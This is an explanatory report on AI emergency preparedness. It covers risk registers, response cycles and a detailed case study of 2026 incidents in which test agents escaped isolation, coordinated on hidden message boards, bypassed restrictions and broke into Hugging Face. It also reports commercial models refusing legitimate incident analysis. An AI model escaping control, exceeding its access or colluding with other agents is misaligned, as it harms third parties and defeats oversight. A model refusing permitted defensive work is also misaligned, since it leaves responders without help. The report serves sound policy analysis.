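# How governments prepare for and respond to AI emergencies

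## What an AI shock is and how states organise for emergencies

Emergency management is the work governments do to prepare for sudden harm, limit it when it comes and repair the damage afterwards. It developed in response to floods, epidemics, industrial accidents and war, and has only recently come to include artificial intelligence (AI). An AI shock is a sudden, large disruption that AI causes or sharply worsens, and that requires a response within days or hours, faster than ordinary policy-making allows. If a government can take two years to consult and legislate, it is dealing with a policy problem rather than an AI shock, however serious the problem is.

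Most harm from AI falls well short of this. It is usually recorded by AI incident, meaning a single event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) proposed a severity scale for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. An incident on their scale harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. A serious incident kills someone or causes grave harm of one of these kinds. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. They class near misses as "hazards" rather than incidents, but emergency planners have reason to keep the two together, since a near miss calls for the same report and investigation. An AI shock is close to an AI disaster,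 but a disaster, unlike a shock, can build up slowly, and an event can be a shock even if the state absorbs it without much strain.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) checks which of ten documented incidents a set of escalation rules would catch. In one, security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The incident was a useful warning but not a shock, because no government had to act that day. Another case was far larger but was not a shock either. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition because it has no onset and no end, so rules triggered by an event would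 either never apply or apply continuously. They suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate, which is also when a standing condition might become a shock.

*Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, a paper from the European think tank CFG, uses the word "shock" for upheaval in the labour market. That upheaval may take years, and it becomes a matter for emergency managers only if it causes a sudden crisis, such as mass unrest.

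### Four ways an AI shock can start

People may use AI to carry out attacks. State-sponsored groups began using AI tools to run autonomous cyber-espionage in late 2025, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026). One Chinese-linked group, GTG-1002, built a system around Claude Code, a coding tool from the US developer Anthropic, and used it to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic then detected and disrupted the campaign.

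Essential services may also lose AI that they rely on. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) describes a simultaneous failure at the major AI providers that brings down banking, healthcare and food distribution.

AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, may act without anyone's authorisation. After a software maintainer rejected a coding agent's proposed change, the agent researched and publicly attacked the maintainer. Gomez and colleagues could not identify the agent's operator or underlying model. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is another example of unauthorised action by an agent.

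Finally, AI may start or worsen a panic in markets or in public information. After Hurricane Helene struck the United States in 2024, police and government agencies spent scarce time rebutting rumours, including one that someone had bulldozed land to hide bodies. RAND's *The Role of AI in Meeting a Great Emergency Management Challenge* (2024) describes this misinformation as AI-powered, but similar rumours circulated long before language models existed, and it is hard to tell how much AI contributed in this case.

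One event can involve several of these types. Wilkinson and colleagues expect cascades, in which a cyberattack triggers market panic or an infrastructure breakdown gives attackers an opening. The types also describe causes, and responders often learn the cause last. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their escalation criteria because responders can rarely establish it when they first sort an event. If a government assigned attacks to one ministry and accidents to another, it would often not know which to call.

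### The emergency-management cycle

Practitioners usually divide emergency management into preparedness, response and recovery. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026), a survey of AI products for emergency managers, covers 45 task areas across the three. A finer division into seven stages (assess, plan, detect, decide, contain, warn, recover) makes it easier to see what each stage must provide for the next. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful example. Before its release, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers.

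Assessment comes first, ideally years before an emergency. Officials estimate how likely an emergency is and how much damage it would do. They often use a risk matrix, which rates hazards by frequency and consequence, as York University's *We need to prepare for the public safety hazards* explains. They then compile a national risk register, a ranked list of emergencies with a reasonable worst-case scenario for each, which is the severe but plausible version that planners prepare for. Planners turn that scenario into a playbook, a written sequence of who does what, and when. For the escaped model, the playbook would name a lead agency to direct the response, list the companies and experts to call, and set the trigger, the observable condition that starts the plan or permits the use of a legal power. Detection depends on that trigger, because a monitor who does not know what counts as an emergency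 cannot report one. The report, with evidence attached, might come from a developer that finds a copy of the model has left its systems, for example, or from a cloud company that notices a customer it cannot account for.

The lead agency then decides whether events meet the trigger and, if they do, issues an order under a legal power. During containment, cloud companies carry out the order by closing accounts, then tell the agency what they have stopped and what is still running. That information is needed to warn other firms and the public about what remains dangerous and what to do about it, although in a fast event the first warning must go out before anything is contained. Recovery involves restoring services and investigating what happened. The findings go back to the people who keep the risk register.

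An emergency response can fail because a single capability is missing. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues judged whether a response would fail without each of 13 government capabilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible, needed 12 of the 13, with no realistic substitute. Biological scenarios needed few. Governments' preparations already have gaps. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response, so whoever detects one has no agreed point at which to raise the alarm. California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society, a non-profit organisation,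 notes that no US federal plan governs what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

### What makes AI emergencies awkward for states

An AI agent that misreads an instruction might place thousands of orders for a part when its owner wanted one. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives this example and draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone understands it. Jackson thinks that fast, unpredictable agents will make such accidents common. Electricity grids already behave this way. In August 2003 a cascade of failures blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, most of it within minutes. Grid engineers rely on automatic breakers because failures spread too fast for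 people to decide on a response, and Jackson's proposal to cap the number of actions an agent can take in an hour follows the same logic.

Private companies own most of the AI systems and hold most of the evidence. A developer can see that its model has helped someone with a weapon, but the resulting harm is visible only to others, such as hospitals and police, who cannot see what led to it. Gomez and colleagues add that developers have the least institutional incentive to report. The state has a similar problem with chemical plants, where the owner knows what is in the tanks but the fire brigade may not. Emergency managers therefore try to learn beforehand which sites hold hazardous materials. Jackson recommends that they similarly learn which local firms run AI that could affect others.

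The source of an AI emergency is also uncertain. It may be a hostile state, a criminal with AI tools, a careless company or an AI agent acting on its own. Disease outbreaks raise the same doubt, because a pathogen may spread naturally or because somebody released it. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require countries to report certain diseases, such as smallpox, whatever their origin, so reporting doesn't depend on knowing who was responsible.

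AI models can also be copied. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot recall it. Theft can put the developer of a closed model in the same position, and Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that such theft could significantly undermine a government's ability to respond. The nearest existing hazard is a computer worm such as WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that copied itself from machine to machine. Worms do not plan, but Somani and colleagues report warning signs of deception and self-preservation in advanced models, alongside autonomous replication.

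An AI emergency may also have no single location. One data centre can run many customers' systems, which makes it hard to pick out one that is misbehaving. Jackson doubts that unprepared responders could always work out in time what to shut down. The data centre may be in another country. Financial crises can also lack a single location. In 2008, losses on American mortgages surfaced in European banks.

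Responders may themselves rely on the models that have failed. The *EMOTR Summary Report* from PNNL, a US national laboratory, is a guide for emergency managers who want to use language models for disaster planning, response and recovery. A hurricane causes a similar problem when it brings down the phone network that ambulance dispatchers rely on. Jackson proposes keeping a fallback that works without AI, even though it costs money and will be less efficient.

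Each of these features has a precedent, and in most cases some profession has at least a partial answer. AI is unusual in that one event could have all these features, while the grid engineers, epidemiologists, bank supervisors and chemical inspectors who have the answers seldom work together.

### Whether AI needs arrangements of its own

Many governments take an all-hazards approach to emergencies, building general functions such as coordination, public warning and emergency supplies that they can use whatever the cause. Supporters of this approach think that AI calls for only small additions. A hospital without power needs a generator whether a storm or an AI agent cut the supply, and Jackson agrees that much existing capability will carry over. Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends training volunteers in first aid and building local stockpiles for large cyberattacks and other civil emergencies,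 on the model of Sweden and Taiwan. Wilkinson and colleagues, who studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, conclude that reform after a crisis works best through existing institutions. Their institute, Chatham House, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks involving AI. Another argument against special plans is that they may prepare a country for the wrong event, as Britain's influenza planning did before COVID-19. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 keeps AI incidents within the country's existing crisis framework.

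The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) criticises that choice. The closest category in the Australian framework is the cyber incident, which affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI system that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these. Officials who treated it as a cyber incident would be unsure who leads, call the wrong people and open the wrong playbook. Others on this side want institutions as well as plans. Wasil and colleagues propose a dedicated US unit, inspectors inside AI companies, agreed triggers and regular drills. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* emphasises staff. It argues that a small team of analysts could have foreseen AI's rising demand for energy, but the federal government lacked the people, mandate and technical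 capacity.

The two camps are closer than they sound, because they disagree only about how much AI-specific planning to add and where. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats the listing as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophe, but an entry in a general emergency plan is also an all-hazards measure. The article in The Strategist likewise calls for an AI category inside the Australian framework, with a dedicated plan beneath it.

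The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues asked whether a generally competent government could field each capability in time without specific preparation. In scenarios of AI-assisted biological attack and cyberattack, it judged that this was possible for several capabilities. Existing institutions coped much less well in scenarios of loss of control, or of AI helping someone to concentrate power. Mobilising institutions helped in more scenarios than almost anything else, but it could change the course of the crisis without placing an unacceptable burden on others in only 4 per cent of them, against 32 per cent for containing a deployed system. These numbers are weak evidence, because the team itself rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and it treated the rankings as tentative. The scenario classes also leave out ordinary outages and market panics, the two cases in which all-hazards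 arrangements probably do best.

Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that the answer differs between stages of the cycle. General arrangements can handle much of the task of looking after people and restoring services, but they are weakest at finding the cause and stopping it. Jackson observes that repair crews clear fallen trees from power lines after a storm, whereas after an outage caused by AI, someone must identify the system responsible, shut it down and clear the bad data it has left behind. Responders may have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, but it is much harder to say whether they may do the same to a data centre they only suspect of hosting the agent. Jackson argues that governments should settle that question before an emergency.

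## The 2026 breaches by AI agents and how the response unfolded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and used login credentials left exposed online to break into the production systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to the test, ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which none of OpenAI's models had solved before. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly inferred that the grading software would require more, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

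The breach was an AI incident but not an AI shock. The agents took source code, credentials and a limited amount of internal data, but no essential service stopped, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models and datasets. The breach is still a useful test of response, partly because conditions were favourable. Both companies had expert staff, and the agents were not trying to do damage. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face noticed that they ran destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only as simulations.

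### The timeline

The public first learned of the breach from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) then gave an account from people familiar with the investigation, and OpenAI published a technical report a month later. Hugging Face also released a detailed timeline, which an IT firm summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Together they give these dates:

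| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices at around this time | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts it down; tests resume on 7 July | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet | OpenAI |
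| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose security team cuts them off on the 13th | Reuters; noze |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach and says it has told law enforcement | Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own network; it begins stopping the tests | OpenAI |
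| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its detailed timeline | noze |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | OpenAI |

The accounts differ on some dates. Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, when the agents were still escaping from OpenAI's test environment, and Reuters' sources also date the escape to about then. OpenAI records the agents accessing the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Reuters reported that the companies first communicated on or around 20 July, three days later than OpenAI says. Both could be right if Reuters' sources did not count a customer's routine question. Reuters also wrote that OpenAI staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, whereas OpenAI dates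 its alert to midday UTC on 19 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that its story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

It is less clear when the FBI learned of the breach. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the matter to law enforcement agencies, without naming them. Reuters learned that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about its agents. At the end of July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) listed the timing among the open questions. If the FBI was one of the agencies Hugging Face meant, the call came no later than 16 July, at least four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

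Which event counts as the first warning sign also depends on the definition. OpenAI's list of events starts on 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to an internal service meant only to supply software. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and agents began using the service as a message board to share what they had learned, including ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

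### Alerts that did not stop the tests

An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. The leaders who could have acted on this did not know about the board or understand its importance about six weeks later, when they handled the takeover of the internal service.

The alert of 27 June reached responders, who traced it to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using the service as a message board, and advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice. One plausible reason is that signs of hacking look normal during a hacking test, so tracing the alert to the test may have reassured responders when it should have worried them. On 5 July responders treated the takeover as a break-in to one piece of software. They blocked the route the agents had used, removed the exposed credentials, told the software's maker about the flaw and let testing resume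 two days later. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

OpenAI finally began to respond because the agents attacked its own internal network, which they turned to after Hugging Face shut them out. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, and at 16:48 one agent created an administrator account. Responders removed 22 such accounts in the first hours of 20 July, about half a day after the alert. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, the company might have taken even longer to discover that they had broken into Hugging Face.

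Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Several layers of its security system produced signals, but according to noze, nobody combined them in time because the alerts did not have a high enough priority. The attack took place over a weekend, and more than 40 per cent of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions happened on the Saturday. An automated system that uses a language model to sort security signals eventually flagged the break-in. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

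OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In June, the default was to let a test continue unless staff had a reason to stop it. The company also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, although OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight about this incident. A page is also useful only if someone acts on it, and in June the people on call had the alert and let the test run.

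### Commercial models refused to help the responders

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first sent the material to commercial frontier models, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The guardrails could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging Face saying they "refused a large part of that work".

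Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own computers. With it they finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken, noze reports. The responders had to decode the rest to be sure of cancelling every stolen credential.

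Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet, in advance, a capable model that they can run themselves, though it does not treat the episode as an argument against guardrails. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Governments might find this harder than a technology firm did. A ministry that bars Chinese models from its network would need an alternative, along with the hardware and staff to run it. Developers could instead approve responders in advance for access with fewer restrictions, but somebody would have to verify their identities, which is slow during an attack.

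Attackers face no such delay. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, said that stripping the guardrails from an open model is "trivial". Experts in the article expected such models to match the July attack within months.

### Later disclosures

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July did not describe the full extent of the agents' activity. In September, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that agents had used the wiki as a message board and that OpenAI had said nothing about it for weeks. Two days later, Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters, drawing on six sets of independent investigators, reported that agents had communicated through more than ten previously undisclosed websites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers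 say* (Nolan, 2026) gave a similar count. Satter and Seetharaman judged that the behaviour fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. The sites' owners lost little, but they could not respond to the activity because OpenAI, the only company able to explain it, had not disclosed it.

Agents had also targeted Hugging Face earlier than the first announcements suggested. They hijacked accounts there and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). OpenAI's technical report had already described agents using other people's Hugging Face credentials that month, though the company said it had no evidence linking this to the July breach.

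Similar incidents happened outside OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed on 4 August that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had twice acted without permission on real outside accounts and services during the institute's cybersecurity tests. Neither action was necessary for the task, according to a letter to OpenAI from US Representative Casar's office. Tests that governments run to get early warning of AI emergencies can therefore cause small emergencies.

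### What public authorities did

The FBI received Hugging Face's report before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. The other official steps on record came after OpenAI had stopped the tests.

State attorneys general, whose duties include enforcing consumer protection law, wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. Their letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), criticised the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated as intended. It cited press reports by Reuters and Tom's Hardware, a technology site, so the states were learning about the incident much as the public was. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, wrongly described an experimental model that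 OpenAI had "released" in July. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release.

Fifteen states had joined the letter, which could request information but not compel it. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena, which the cybersecurity outlet CyberScoop reported two days later.

California had a stronger legal position. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico. When Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he obtained a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. He could therefore examine whether OpenAI had kept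 those commitments, as well as whether it had broken general consumer protection or data security laws. This was partly luck, since he had the agreement only because OpenAI had wanted to restructure.

Members of Congress had less leverage, because an individual member cannot compel a company to hand over records. Representative Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August to ask for the agents' logs, among other things, and OpenAI replied on 31 August without them. In a second letter, Casar called the reply "insufficient" (Representative Casar's office, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote on 9 September to object to OpenAI's reported restrictions on independent auditing of the failures (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

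These were ways to find out what had gone wrong and perhaps penalise it, but none was designed to stop an agent that was still running.

### Whether it was an ordinary security failure

Some observers think AI's role in the breaches distracts from familiar mistakes. According to noze, the most solid lesson "is not about AI". A configuration error had given one shared account administrator rights across several of Hugging Face's internal systems, and software could access important keys it didn't need. Many companies have similar weaknesses. OpenAI gave many test environments the same credentials and switched off safeguards on an exceptionally persistent model to measure what its agents could do. It later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the stricter settings it uses for ChatGPT.

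Hugging Face replies that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Most of the agents' actions failed, but the agents could keep trying until something worked, and in a weekend they found a configuration error that a human intruder might have missed for years. They also found flaws that the software's makers did not know about, which routine security maintenance would not have removed.

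The agents' influence on one another is harder to fit into the sceptical account. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent reasoned that it should not attack real outside systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Security teams have long dealt with careless staff and hostile outsiders, but they have much less experience with software that reverses its decision to hold back because other software has set a deadline.

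The sceptics are largely right about prevention. Tighter permissions and a properly isolated test environment would probably have stopped this attack. Their argument is less helpful once an attack has begun, when responders need to know who is behind it and how to stop it. Emergency planners also have to assume that some organisations will be careless, since many industrial accidents begin with a known fault that nobody fixed.

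### Gaps in the response

For several days each company had part of the explanation. Hugging Face had a record of the attack but thought that a hijacked commercial model or an open-weight one might be behind it. OpenAI had signs of trouble on its own network but no reason to connect them to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its attacker had stolen them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. A public body that collected such clues from victims and asked AI developers about them might have connected the two incidents sooner.

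A reporting deadline alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI did not know before 20 July that its agents had broken into another company. But it knew on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal services. A duty to report that takeover could have given a government six days' warning of the breach, if someone there had understood what the takeover meant.

Hugging Face could lock the agents out but could not shut them down, and they kept operating inside OpenAI for another six days. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of internal models by 23 July, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. An official who had ordered a shutdown on 20 July would have had to rely on the company's assurance that it was complete.

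Outsiders have also had trouble finding out why the early warnings failed. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alert of 27 June and the takeover found on 5 July. Investigators have little beyond OpenAI's own account of the decision to let the tests continue, and the company says it is still reviewing how it responded. Its new plan will specify who may pause a test, isolate a system or notify affected parties, but the published list of those decisions does not include when to contact a government.

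## How AI enters national risk registers

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026, a day after Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out of its systems and two days before the breach became public. The register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Officials use both documents to decide which emergencies to plan for, so a department has little reason to write a playbook for an event that is in neither.

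### How the UK makes its register

UK officials look for new risks by consulting experts in government, science and industry. In 2026 they added a cyber-attack on water infrastructure after reported attacks on the water sector, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Each risk has an owner, the lead department for that type of emergency. In England, for example, the environment department, Defra, leads on disruption to the water supply, according to the UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023). The owner joins the process early because it also scores the risk.

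With help from experts, the owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which excludes highly unlikely variations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarises the scenario for water, in which an attacker gets into the systems that run a water company's equipment and plants destructive malware. The company can no longer see or control what the equipment is doing. A large population loses its water supply and sewerage, some people die, and recovery takes several months.

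Next comes the scoring. In an internal account of the process released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Cabinet Office staff send the owner a spreadsheet to fill in with the scenario's likelihood and impact. Likelihood means the chance that the scenario happens at least once in five years, or in two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. For accidents and natural hazards, assessors use data and modelling. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of the target. They score impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine these into one number. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) sets out the scales, with deaths and cost as two of the indicators of impact:

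| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The water attack scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an impact score of 3 in 2026 means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches the 2025 scale. Panels of outside experts, each with an independent chair, then challenge the owner's work.

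Finally, officials turn the scenarios into planning assumptions, which describe the consequences that many risks share, such as a town without water. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes an internal assessment of 23 response capabilities against these assumptions. In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated team had the job of challenging that assessment.

### What the scores can hide

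If an event has the same probability p every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of at least one event in five years is 1 − (1 − p)^5, where (1 − p)^5 is the chance of five years without one. The invented figures below compare a rare AI failure that cripples several essential services with a frequent, much smaller outage at an AI provider. For simplicity, the impact score depends only on cost.

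| | Rare, large failure | Frequent, small outage |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability | 0.5% | 30% |
| Chance of at least one in five years | 2.5% | 83% |
| Likelihood score | 3 | 5 |
| Cost of each event | £200 billion | £300 million |
| Impact score | 5 | 3 |
| Average number of events in five years | 0.025 | 1.5 |
| Expected cost over five years | £5 billion | £450 million |

Multiplying the two scores, as many organisations do in their own registers, gives 15 in both cases. Yet the expected cost of the rare failure is 11 times higher. One reason is that each step up the likelihood scale multiplies the probability by about five, whereas each step up the cost scale multiplies the loss by ten. The UK government avoids this mistake by plotting the two scores on a matrix instead of multiplying them.

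Risks in the same square of a matrix can still differ widely. A failure with the same annual probability that cost £20 billion would also score 3 and 5, although its expected cost is only £500 million. The top band has no upper limit, so an event that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed two million. The loss-of-control scenarios that worry people most about AI would all fall in that band. Expected cost also understates the case for preparing for them, since a government can absorb many losses of £300 million but might struggle to recover from one of £200 billion.

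Another difficulty is that likelihood is assessed over two years for attacks and five years for accidents. An event with an annual probability of 1.5 per cent has a 3 per cent chance of happening in two years and a 7.3 per cent chance in five, so it would score 3 as an attack and 4 as an accident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face deliberately, in the sense that they were trying to get in, but no person had told them to. An assessor would have to decide whether to treat such an event as an attack or an accident before calculating its likelihood.

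### AI as a chronic risk

The UK's 2026 register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. None of the most significant risks or new entries described in the government's guide is an AI emergency. The closest new entry is "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024.

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks do damage gradually over many years, while acute risks are distinct events that require an emergency response. Chronic risks have their own publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025, which covers 26 of them. The government assessed them using literature reviews, workshops about possible futures and maps of how risks interact, because it considered probability scores less useful for systemic, lasting problems. The AI entry discusses bias, fraud, disinformation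 and lost jobs. It also links AI to two kinds of acute risk, since frontier models might help people design biological weapons or carry out more sophisticated cyber-attacks. It doesn't discuss loss of control, even though frontier models are its main subject.

The government also officially treats AI as a risk that can make other risks worse. Whenever it updates the register, the owner of each acute risk must explain how chronic risks such as AI could aggravate it. The owner of the water attack risk, for instance, should consider whether AI lets less skilled people attempt such an attack.

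In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. Jarvis (2026) made no commitment in the Cabinet Office's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*. He said that the technology department, DSIT, kept a separate AI risk register that included such scenarios, but he gave no details of them.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had objected to the absence of AI from the acute risks as early as 2023. There is a reasonable case for the government's approach, because AI mostly causes sudden harm through some other hazard, such as a failed power grid or a new pathogen. An AI-assisted attack on a water company, for example, would have much the same consequences as any other attack, and a separate AI version of every entry would make the register longer without making it more useful. But the approach does not suit an agent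 that copies itself across many networks and has no single target. Such an event would be acute by the government's own definition, and planners could not prepare for it by adding a paragraph about AI to each of the other entries. It would probably be better to keep AI as an aggravator in most of the register and add one acute entry for agents that act outside anyone's control.

### Who owns the risk and who pays

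None of the first 44 types of emergency in the UK government's 2023 list of lead departments is specifically about AI. The lead department depends on which service fails, so the Treasury leads if payments stop and the energy department leads if the power goes out. The closest AI had to an owner was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government decided to abolish in July 2026. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that AI policy and dealings with the AI Security Institute were to move to the Cabinet Office. If the AI risk register moves too, the Cabinet Office will own a risk and also run the system that checks on risk owners. Westminster Brief's *National Resilience Planning* (2026) reports that a minister promised updated guidance for lead departments by the end of the year.

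A place on the register brings no budget, but it gives the risk's owner a scenario with numbers, which helps when asking the Treasury for staff and equipment. Chronic risks have no such scenario, and the measures listed in the UK government's analysis are only examples that may not represent current policy. Ministers can still find money by other routes, as they did for the AI Security Institute. It is unclear how much will go to emergencies of any kind. The government aims to spend 1.5 per cent of GDP on security and resilience, but a parliamentary committee that asked which new projects this would fund got "only vague answers", according to a June 2026 debate recorded by Westminster Brief.

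### Other governments

The United States has addressed AI through the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years and to repeat the assessment every ten years. That interval is poorly suited to AI, which changes much faster than hazards such as supervolcanoes. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), written to meet the requirement, covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. It treats AI as a hazard that could worsen other catastrophes and could also destabilise governments and infrastructure directly.

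US intelligence agencies report every year, but for a different purpose than national risk registers. PRIA's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary on their latest report, notes that they consider AI central to strategic competition. That view supports export controls and industrial spending but gives emergency managers little to plan with.

In the EU, member states assess their own national risks and send summaries to the European Commission. Separately, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". Under a voluntary code of practice linked to the Act, these include loss of control, weapons, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. The EU is therefore more explicit about AI risks than the UK's public register, but it relies on developers to assess them, and developers have no duty to plan for hospitals or power stations.

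China, whose national emergency plan lists AI security incidents, comes closest to treating AI as an acute risk.

### Whether a register can cope with AI

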